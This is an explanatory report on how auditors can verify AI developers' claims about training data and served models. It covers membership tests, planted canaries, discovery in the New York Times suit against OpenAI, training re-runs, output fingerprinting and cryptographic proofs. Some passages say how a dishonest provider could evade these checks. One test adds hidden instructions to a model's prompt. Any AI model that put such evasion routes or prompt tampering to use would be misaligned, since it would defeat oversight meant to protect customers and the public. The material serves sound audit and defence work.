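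A model's failure to reproduce a document is weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. Models memorise only some of their training data, and the developer may block the output. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. The auditor should test the model without such a filter.

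Membership tests use a model's loss on a document to infer whether the document was in the training data. Loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on, so the tests flag a document if its loss is below some threshold. Calculating the loss requires the probability the model gives each token, which a developer may not provide through its API.

The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of documents outside the training data that it flags. Suppose a test flags half of the documents that were in the training data. A flag then multiplies the odds that a document was in the data by 50 if the test flags 1% of other documents, but by only 1.25 if it flags 40% of them. An auditor who doesn't know the false-positive rate can't distinguish these cases, even if the model's loss on the document is very low.

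To measure how often a test wrongly flags documents as training data, auditors need documents that were certainly not in the training data but otherwise resemble the suspect ones. They often can't get them. Suppose a model's training data end in 2025, and the auditor calibrates the test on news articles from 2026. The model will predict these articles badly because the names and events are new to it. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of them could wrongly flag 40% of the 2024 articles that weren't in the training data, because the test partly measures an article's age.

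A publisher can plant marked data in its web pages to test later whether a developer trained a model on them. For each of 20 pages, the publisher writes two equally natural versions of a sentence, tosses a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other secret. If the developer never used the pages, the model is as likely to favour the secret version as the published one, and the chance that it favours the published version on 17 or more pages is about 0.13%. The publisher knows this false-positive rate because the coin tosses determine it. The publisher should commit to the lists of published and secret sentences before publication.

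Planted data can still leave no trace, because a filter may remove a strange sentence or the model may not learn a sentence it reads only once. If another website copies the page, a positive result shows that the developer trained on the text, but not that it took the text from the publisher. These tests cannot replace the manifest, because they can show that particular documents were in the data but not that nothing else was.

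### Inspection in the copyright suits against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers have brought related suits. The publishers' experts have since inspected training data and chat logs under court supervision. Much of the public detail comes from one side's account, a motion in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing them. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that, in reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the motion mischaracterises routine practices.

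For the training data, OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the datasets on laptops it supplied. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the parties to set it up in September 2024. The News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software and shut down searches in progress.

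In November 2024 the New York Times told the court hearing its lawsuit against OpenAI that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of its experts' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. It also says that no data were lost and that the Times only had to repeat its searches. Both accounts concern the experts' work rather than the training data. An auditor can guard against such a loss by agreeing on permanent storage and keeping an outside copy of every script, with hashes of the results.

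The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. A district judge rejected the offer in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). Even if that were true, 2,000 would be relevant, and under its offer OpenAI's search would have determined which of them the publishers saw.

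A random sample of twenty million conversations is large enough for most purposes. If ChatGPT copied an article in one conversation per million, the sample would contain about 20 examples. It matters more whether the sample was still random when the experts received it. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced over a million conversations, or 5%, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their motion, they count the second group as another 5%, for a total of 10%, but it is 3.7%, so the total is about 8.7%.

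Suppose that 0.1% of the remaining original conversations contain copied text. The rate for the sample as first drawn could then be anywhere from 0.09%, if none of the replaced conversations contained copied text, to 8.7%, if all of them did. The upper figure is far too pessimistic, but only evidence about the missing conversations can narrow the range. The News Plaintiffs argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. If OpenAI kept records of the missing conversations' dates, lengths and tool use, an auditor could test for that by comparing them with those of the replacements.

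The deletions also affected the set of logs from which OpenAI drew the sample. Wang (2025) recalls in *Order* that in January 2025 she refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs and had destroyed billions since the suit began. OpenAI says it resisted the order to defend users who had nothing to do with the case. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

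OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and called the data unusable. OpenAI says it masked personal information to protect its users. In January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, it supplied a version with fewer redactions. A short trial on 1,000 conversations would probably have exposed the problem months earlier.

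The longest dispute is over what OpenAI could search. In 2024 it told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data, and in 2025 that it had no system for searching large sets of chat logs. The News Plaintiffs say that an OpenAI witness contradicted both statements under oath in April 2026. They say an internal programme called Project Giraffe had built such tools and had assembled 78 million anonymised conversations by June 2023. OpenAI had told the court that Giraffe's analysis addressed a different question from the publishers'. Auditors can avoid some of this argument by asking the company at the start to disclose every search it has already run on its own data.

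The publishers spent months trying to obtain the 78 million conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI told them the dataset had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers suspect OpenAI either hid it there or lost track of it. In either case, a manifest describing each dataset on the machine would have let their experts start work on those conversations a year earlier.

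## Re-running parts of the recorded training and outputs

A developer can write a convincing list of training batches after a run has finished. An auditor can test the list by loading a recorded checkpoint, training it on the listed batches, and comparing the result with the next recorded checkpoint. If the developer used other data, the weights should differ. The auditor can test deployment logs in the same way, by giving the declared model a logged prompt and working out whether it would have returned the logged answer.

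### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes how to check a training record by re-running parts of the training. The method was meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model itself, for example after someone stole a copy, but an auditor can follow the same steps.

During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It encrypts these records for the auditor, signs them, and publishes or timestamps the result. The developer can keep the examples themselves until the auditor asks for a particular batch, because the hashes prevent a later swap. The auditor then

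1. tests whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers, or asks for a separate proof if the developer began with an existing model;
2. measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints;
3. picks the largest movements in each pass through the dataset;
4. loads the earlier checkpoint of each chosen pair and repeats the recorded steps;
5. accepts the pair if the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

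Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. Their test of the starting weights detected prior training after an average of seven steps for ResNet-20 and one step for ResNet-50. They check only the largest weight changes, both to save computing and because genuine steps tend to be small, which makes an invented checkpoint easier to expose where the weights change a lot.

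To re-run part of a large model's training, the auditor usually needs more than the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and a re-run that starts without them will drift from the original immediately. A checkpoint that stores both averages and a precise copy of each weight, at four bytes per number, takes up 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. The weights alone, at two bytes each, would take up 140. A thousand of the larger checkpoints take up 840 terabytes, so a developer has to plan for this kind of audit before the run begins.

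### Proof of training data

Other researchers later showed that a dishonest party could forge proofs that passed these checks. Jia and colleagues had also assumed that a forger wants to spend less on computing than honest training would cost. A developer hiding part of its dataset has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more to forge a record of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set out to catch any forger who has a realistic amount of computing power. In their scheme, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript consisting of the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

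Choi and colleagues responded to the forgeries partly by tying the random seed to the dataset. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. If a developer swapped in a cleaner dataset after training, the new order would not fit its checkpoints.

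The test of that fit relies on memorisation, since a model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. The auditor samples 1% of the documents from each segment (the training between two checkpoints) and measures the model's loss on them before and after the segment. The loss should fall further on these documents than on documents from the rest of the run. If the recorded order were wrong, only about half of the sampled documents would improve by more than the median for the rest of the run. The chance of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would then be about 0.004%.

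The auditor can run this test on every segment because it takes only about 1.3% of the original computation. The test measures loss four times, each on 1% of the data, and measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training (4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%).

The auditor flags a segment if the model's loss on that segment's documents falls too little, if its loss on documents held back from training jumps, or if the weights move unusually far. The auditor then re-trains the flagged segments and some others chosen at random. The random ones matter because if a developer used undisclosed data throughout the run, no segment would stand out from its neighbours.

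Choi and colleagues tested the scheme on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments of 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. Four A40 chips were enough for all the experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added undisclosed data to a single segment of GPT-2's training: either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions because an auditor can't measure the loss on documents that aren't in the transcript. But the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and re-training the segment produced clearly different weights. In another experiment, the researchers skipped some of the listed documents. For GPT-2, the loss measurements consistently distinguished a segment with 5% of its documents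 missing from an honest one. The measurements also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest, which had 70 million weights.

The paper plots these differences but gives no overall rate of false alarms or misses, and it describes the protocol as an opening proposal without a proof of security. According to the paper, the protocol can miss a modest amount of undisclosed data in a few segments, so it can't rule out a copyright violation or a backdoor (a rare input that makes the model misbehave). Small direct edits to the weights are also hard to detect, and the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist in advance.

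### How many segments to check

Re-training a segment costs about as much as training it did, so the auditor has to sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of equal length and 50 of them are false. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is about

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The exact figure is 95.8%, because the auditor doesn't pick the same segment twice. Re-training 60 of the 1,000 segments takes 6% of the original computation. If only one segment is false, the auditor has a 6% chance of finding it this way.

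| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one by checking 60 | Segments to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% | 57 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 5 | 27% | 450 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

Re-training even 6% of a large model's run is expensive. A run on 2,000 chips for 90 days uses 4.32 million chip-hours, so re-training 6% of it (60 segments) takes about 259,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $520,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit.

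In the earlier example of mismatched token counts, 0.1 trillion of the 11.2 trillion tokens came from outside the manifest, which is 0.9% of the run, or about nine segments. If the developer used those tokens in nine consecutive segments, a sample of 60 segments would have a 43% chance of including at least one of them. If it spread them over the whole run, every segment's record would be slightly wrong, and the auditor might not be able to tell this from ordinary variation between runs.

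Auditors can improve these odds by also re-running suspicious segments, such as those just after a crash or a late change to the dataset. As with sampled minutes of network traffic, they should choose segments only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints and batches. Weight snapshots recorded by the chips would be a better starting point than the developer's checkpoints.

Few auditors have 2,000 chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor has to re-train only short pieces. A segment of 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps gives 100 pieces. If one piece is false, an auditor who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

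### Why honest re-runs differ

Even an honest developer usually can't repeat its own training exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. It adds 0.4 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,000, then adds another 0.4 and again gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and how they group them depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the work.

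Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences between a re-run and the original grow. Jia and colleagues measured this for ResNet-20. After one step, the distance between the re-run and the original was 0.1% of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. After a full run of 78,000 steps, it was 95.5%, even though the re-run used the same starting weights and the same data in the same order as the original.

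An auditor therefore has to start each re-run from a recent checkpoint. Repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights can't verify it, even with unlimited computing power. For these small models, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data kept the error well below that of a full re-run, and many developers already save that often.

Software libraries offer settings that force some operations to run in a fixed order. For ResNet-20, these settings reduced the full-run error to 57%, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

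*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports a more successful method. When a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values, one chip may round it up and another may round it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded certain results, and the auditor's software rounds the same way. With this method, training ResNet-50 and GPT-2 gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. The paper reduces the storage needed for the logs by encoding them compactly and recording fewer rounding decisions.

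When the results are identical, the auditor no longer needs a tolerance and can just compare a hash of the re-trained weights with a hash of the recorded ones. The method also arranges the weights in a Merkle tree so that the two sides can compare them efficiently. An auditor who had repeated an entire run of 1,000 segments could find the first mismatch in ten comparisons, as with the hourly roots of a log. But ResNet-50 and GPT-2 are tiny compared with a frontier model, and a developer would have to start logging its rounding before training began.

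### Setting a tolerance

When re-runs aren't exact, the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. Choi and colleagues take the distance between the re-trained and the recorded checkpoint and divide it by the distance the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the two runs. If the weights moved an average of ten units and the re-run ended 0.3 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 3%.

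The auditor can measure how much results normally vary by repeating a few segments several times on each type of chip the developer used. The tolerance should be higher than this variation and lower than the error a false record would cause, which the auditor can estimate by deliberately training on the wrong data. Jia and colleagues set the upper limit at the distance between two unrelated models. That may be low enough to settle who owns a model, but it is far too high for an auditor looking for undisclosed training documents.

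False alarms become more likely as the auditor checks more segments. If a tolerance wrongly rejects 1% of honest segments, an auditor who checks 60 has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should repeat any segment that fails. Rounding errors vary between repetitions, so an honest checkpoint should usually pass the next time if the auditor uses the same kind of hardware as the developer, while a checkpoint that came from different data should keep failing.

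A tolerance always lets some false records through, because it reduces billions of weights to a single distance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall within the same threshold. One extra document in a batch of thousands may change the weights by less than rounding does, and an entirely different dataset may sometimes account for the same weights. An auditor who reports that a segment passed should therefore also report the tolerance and the smallest false addition the test would have caught.

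### Checking logged outputs

When a customer complains about a chatbot's mortgage advice, the log names the model that supposedly gave it. The auditor wants to know whether that model wrote the answer or a cheaper or faulty version did. The mismatch can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies scored only 61–72% for how closely the model's tool calls matched those of a reference version.

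Sending the prompt again and comparing the answers doesn't work well. Models usually generate words partly at random, and rounding can change an answer even with the randomness switched off. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model run 1,000 times on the same prompt without randomness produced 80 different answers. Specially written software can make the answers identical, but only on the same type of chip with the same setup.

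It is better to give the model the prompt and the logged answer together than to have it write the answer again. The model can then process all the tokens in one pass, which is also faster. It calculates intermediate numbers called activations, which the auditor can compare with a record made when the model first wrote the answer.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) made that record small enough to keep. For every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Storing all of that layer's activations for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, even for the small Llama 3.1 8B model. The fingerprints for a million answers of 500 tokens each would take about four gigabytes.

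The auditor recalculates the 128 values and counts how many have a different binary exponent, which is roughly a different order of magnitude. The answer fails if the count exceeds 38 or if the remaining values are too far apart. In tests with different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed for honest answers. When the researchers added a hidden instruction, such as to advertise a vitamin supplement or praise tacos, at least 67 differed. With a different model, at least 125 did.

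Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses. However, they chose the limits after studying some of the same measurements, so the method may do worse on other models and chips. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring than the lack of errors. They also warn that the method may not work well with small changes to a prompt, light additional training, or models that run on 8-bit numbers.

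A valid fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the answer through the declared model. An employee who rewrites a logged answer could also compute a new fingerprint for it, so the provider should commit to each fingerprint as soon as it is computed.

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking the random choices too. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed should nearly always get the same token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

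Where the tokens don't match, the auditor calculates

difference = highest total − total of the logged token

Suppose the auditor's totals are 7.31 for "loan" and 7.30 for "mortgage". If the log has "mortgage", its total is only 0.01 below that of "loan", which rounding can easily explain. If the logged token instead has a total of 4.00, the difference is 3.31, too large to be plausibly due to rounding. The auditor averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

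The researchers tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They looked for 4-bit quantization, in which a provider saves money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished this from honest service almost perfectly. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits is a milder change, and it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the words.

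These results also depend on what the auditor accepts as honest. When the honest sample for the largest model included two types of chip, the main score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. When the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, it could do so within a few thousand tokens. For the same model, the main analysis left Hugging Face's software out of the honest sample because its outputs deviated about as much as those of a model with compressed memory. An auditor should make any such choice before seeing the provider's results.

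An auditor can re-run a recorded output only if the deployment log holds the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, the exact tokens, the seed and sampling settings, a hash of the weights, and the type of chip and software. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not require seeds or hashes, so a log can comply with the law and still lack the information needed for a re-run. The provider should also fix its seeds in advance, for example by deriving each one from the request number. Otherwise it could search for a seed that produces the answer it wants to show.

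Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and simulated bugs but did not test edited logs. A rewritten sentence should still be detectable, because its tokens would rarely match those generated by re-running the model with the same seed. But averaging over 10,000 tokens could hide the edit, so an auditor looking for edits should check each answer separately.

The same methods might help with reinforcement learning, which proof of training data doesn't cover. An auditor could check whether the recorded checkpoint produced the recorded attempts, rerun the grader on its recorded inputs, and repeat the training step. These checks could expose a developer that dropped or replaced attempts.

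Both methods require the model's weights. Anyone can use either method on an open model, but for a closed one the auditor has to work on the developer's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights secret without this arrangement, but they are still far too slow for everyday use.

### When the auditor has only an interface

An auditor who can only send prompts to a service can't re-run one of its past answers. The service may have changed since then, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically can't control the sampling or see the internal logs. They can test only whether the service currently behaves like the declared model.

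For an open model, the auditor can run a local copy and compare its answers with the service's at temperature zero. No seed is necessary, because the service should always choose the token with the highest score. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this as a spot check for honest mistakes. A dishonest provider could pass it by using the right model only for such requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) similarly warns that providers may recognise test questions, or mix the declared model's answers with those of a substitute.

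At other temperatures, the auditor has to compare many answers statistically. Karvonen and colleagues report that one such method generates about 100 reference answers per prompt and still can't reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Detection is even harder when a provider mixes replaced answers with genuine ones. If it replaces 2% of its answers, 300 prompts will return about six replaced ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that low replacement rates are the hardest to detect and the most commercially relevant, because the provider saves money while most answers stay the same.

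Honest providers also differ in ways they rarely document, including temperature, repetition penalties, default instructions and software. An auditor who compares a service with a single local setup can mistake any of these differences for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own audit makes this mistake. The audit estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute model and flags the service if that share seems too high.

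| What the provider changed | Estimated share of substituted answers | How often the audit raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, to 1.5 or 2.0 | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 14% | 61% |
| The model, for every answer | 53% | 78% |

The audit missed 22% of complete substitutions and estimated that only about half of the answers came from another model when all of them did. The paper emphasises how well the audit distinguishes a new model from a small change in temperature. A flag is fairly strong evidence in that comparison, because substitution is almost ten times as likely to trigger one. But a change in reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before answering, triggered a flag nearly as often as a change of model. If an auditor initially considers substitution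 and a change in reasoning effort equally likely, a flag raises the probability of substitution only from 50% to 56%.

If the developer of a closed model won't give the auditor the weights, it could run the declared checkpoint on a separate machine while the auditor watches and checks the checkpoint's hash against an earlier commitment. The auditor would then send the same prompts to that machine and, through ordinary customer accounts, to the public service. If the two sets of answers differ more than repeated sets from the separate machine do, the service is running either another model or undisclosed settings, and the auditor can ask the developer which.

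## Proofs that spare the developer from handing over its data

Re-running training or checking logged answers requires data, checkpoints and weights that developers are reluctant to release. Auditors can work on the developer's own machines, but then nobody else can repeat the test, so the public has to trust the auditors' result.

Two techniques could let a developer support a claim about its data or weights without showing them to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets its reader check that a computation on secret inputs gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about those inputs. Trusted hardware is a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

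### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a released model on a certain dataset with a certain program. It first commits to the dataset, the program and the starting weights, using a single Merkle root to cover all the documents. It then trains the model and keeps the intermediate results, which it uses to construct the proof. The auditor runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

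Checking the proof has to take much less work than the training did. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating this in the usual way takes a trillion small multiplications. But the auditor can pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and test whether

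A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 300 million operations. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Some proof systems do their arithmetic with about two billion whole numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. In those systems, an incorrect C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

The auditor would still need the tables for this test, so zero-knowledge systems make the developer do the arithmetic. The developer commits to the tables, then answers random questions about them with a few numbers that must be consistent with the commitments and with one another. It mixes random numbers into the answers so that the answers reveal nothing about the tables. A developer that knew the questions in advance could design a false table to satisfy them. The developer's software therefore computes the questions from a hash of the commitments,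 which nobody can predict before the commitments exist.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. For every step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the weights changed as the declared program requires, and that the step began with the weights the previous step produced. The software combines these proofs into one file of about four megabytes, which takes under 0.2 seconds to check. When the researchers secretly raised the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

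### How large a model the proofs can handle

A proof of training must cover running the model, calculating each weight's share of the error, and updating the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training runs are long and often involve randomness, and that each step depends on the last. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves complete training steps for image classifiers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation, freezing the original weights and training small extra tables beside them. Akgül and colleagues also use LoRA.

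Other systems prove that a committed model gave a certain answer. zkLLM did this in 2024 for models with up to 13 billion weights, still the record for language models when *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviewed the field in June 2026. Anthropic's FlashProve and the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) have since far exceeded that record. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses.

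| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Time to prove | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million weights | 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step; the proofs combine into a whole run | Not stated | 17–31 seconds | Akgül and colleagues |
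| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit | Karvonen and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | A whole answer, up to 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per passage, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

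Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Akgül and colleagues don't name the model they fine-tuned, so their times are hard to compare with anyone else's. They also describe one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which would take 3,125 steps, but report combining proofs of 10,000 steps per pass. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of a proof separately on artificial numbers and added the times up. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg, who developed the rival system Sable. Solberg concedes that FlashProve's proofs are smaller and, unlike Sable's, hide the weights.

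Proofs of training are still far from practical for frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights released in 2024, on 16,384 chips at an estimated cost of $60–120 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself, so the proof for a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

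They propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only samples. The developer would make its training exactly repeatable and publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step. An auditor would pick a step, the developer would run it again, and a proof would cover randomly chosen entries in its tables. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a prototype would take about three years. Most of the extra cost comes from making training repeatable, and they measured that part on a model with only seven billion weights. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and it leaves thirteen problems open.

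### Proving logged answers

Proofs of a model's answers are much closer to practical use. Once an answer exists, a prover can process all its tokens together, as an auditor does when re-running a logged answer. Sable works this way, and Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but that estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for every token.

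At that price, a company could prove 299 randomly chosen answers for about $19, in less than eight hours on one chip. If all the proofs were valid, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the logged answers came from a different model or had been altered. Proving a million answers would cost about $64,000.

However, these proofs work with whole numbers, while companies usually serve models that calculate with rounded fractions. Solberg's whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. A long answer from the ordinary version would therefore almost certainly contain tokens that the whole-number version would not have chosen, so even an honest company could not prove that its model produced the answer. The company would have to serve the whole-number version from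 the start, which few would do just to satisfy an auditor. Solberg's whole-number versions of two later models scored within two percentage points of the ordinary versions on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Because Sable doesn't hide the weights completely, Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. He estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that gives up more secrecy to gain speed. The company commits to all the model's intermediate results and reveals only those along a path through the network, together with the weights that produced them. For a seven-billion-weight model, checking this takes about 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to construct a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

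In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove that answers came from a model as companies actually serve it. The company commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers a random sample of that record, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Those settings would catch a company that routes customers to a cheaper model, but not an employee who rewrote one sentence of a logged answer. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song works independently and has mostly tested small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

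### What trusted hardware signs

Many server processors and some AI chips can set up an enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts in an enclave, the chip computes a hash of the program, called its measurement. The chip can then sign a report that contains the measurement and a short value from the program, such as a hash of the dataset it read and the weights it produced. The manufacturer certifies the chip's signing key with its own root key.

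An auditor who receives such a report checks that

1. the signature leads back to the manufacturer's root key;
2. the measurement matches a program whose source code the auditor has read and compiled;
3. the chip's built-in software is not a version with known flaws;
4. the report contains a random number that the auditor has just sent, so it isn't an old report;
5. the hash of the dataset matches the developer's earlier commitment.

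Without the source code, the rest of the list would be nearly useless, because a chip signs for a faulty filter just as it does for a good one.

An auditor could also run its own tests this way. In the earlier example of mismatched token counts, the auditor could write a program that matches every document in the training batches against the manifest and outputs three totals. The developer would read the program to confirm that it outputs nothing else, then run it in an enclave in its own data centre. The auditor would get the totals without seeing any of the documents.

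Enclaves need much less computation than proofs, but published tests cover little of what a frontier audit would need. Akgül and colleagues ran the software that selects training batches in an enclave, which slowed training by 3–6%. The training arithmetic ran outside the enclave, so the signature covers the choice of data and settings but not the resulting weights. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems whose signed records cover more. Atlas uses Intel's enclaves to log the steps of training and deployment. AICert uses a TPM, a security chip that records which software a machine loaded when it started, to tie a dataset and settings to the finished weights. AICert supports only fine-tuning in one prepared software package.

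The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists three things that could fail: the manufacturer's root keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Anyone who obtained a root key could sign reports for computations that never happened. Each scheme also works only on particular chips. Song notes that attestation for confidential-computing GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

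Researchers have published physical attacks on enclave hardware, and vendors generally reply that their guarantees don't cover someone who can tamper with the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a bigger problem in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because a cloud customer mainly fears other customers and outside hackers, while an auditor may suspect the company that owns the machine. Running the enclave in someone else's data centre would reduce the risk, if the developer is willing to send its data there.

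### Signed bills of materials

A bill of materials for a model lists the dataset, base model, settings and software used to make it, usually with hashes. If the developer writes the list, a signature shows only who wrote it. Vandendriessche and colleagues built AIBoMGen so that the training platform writes the list instead. A user uploads the data, the model and the settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes every file and signs the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file has changed.

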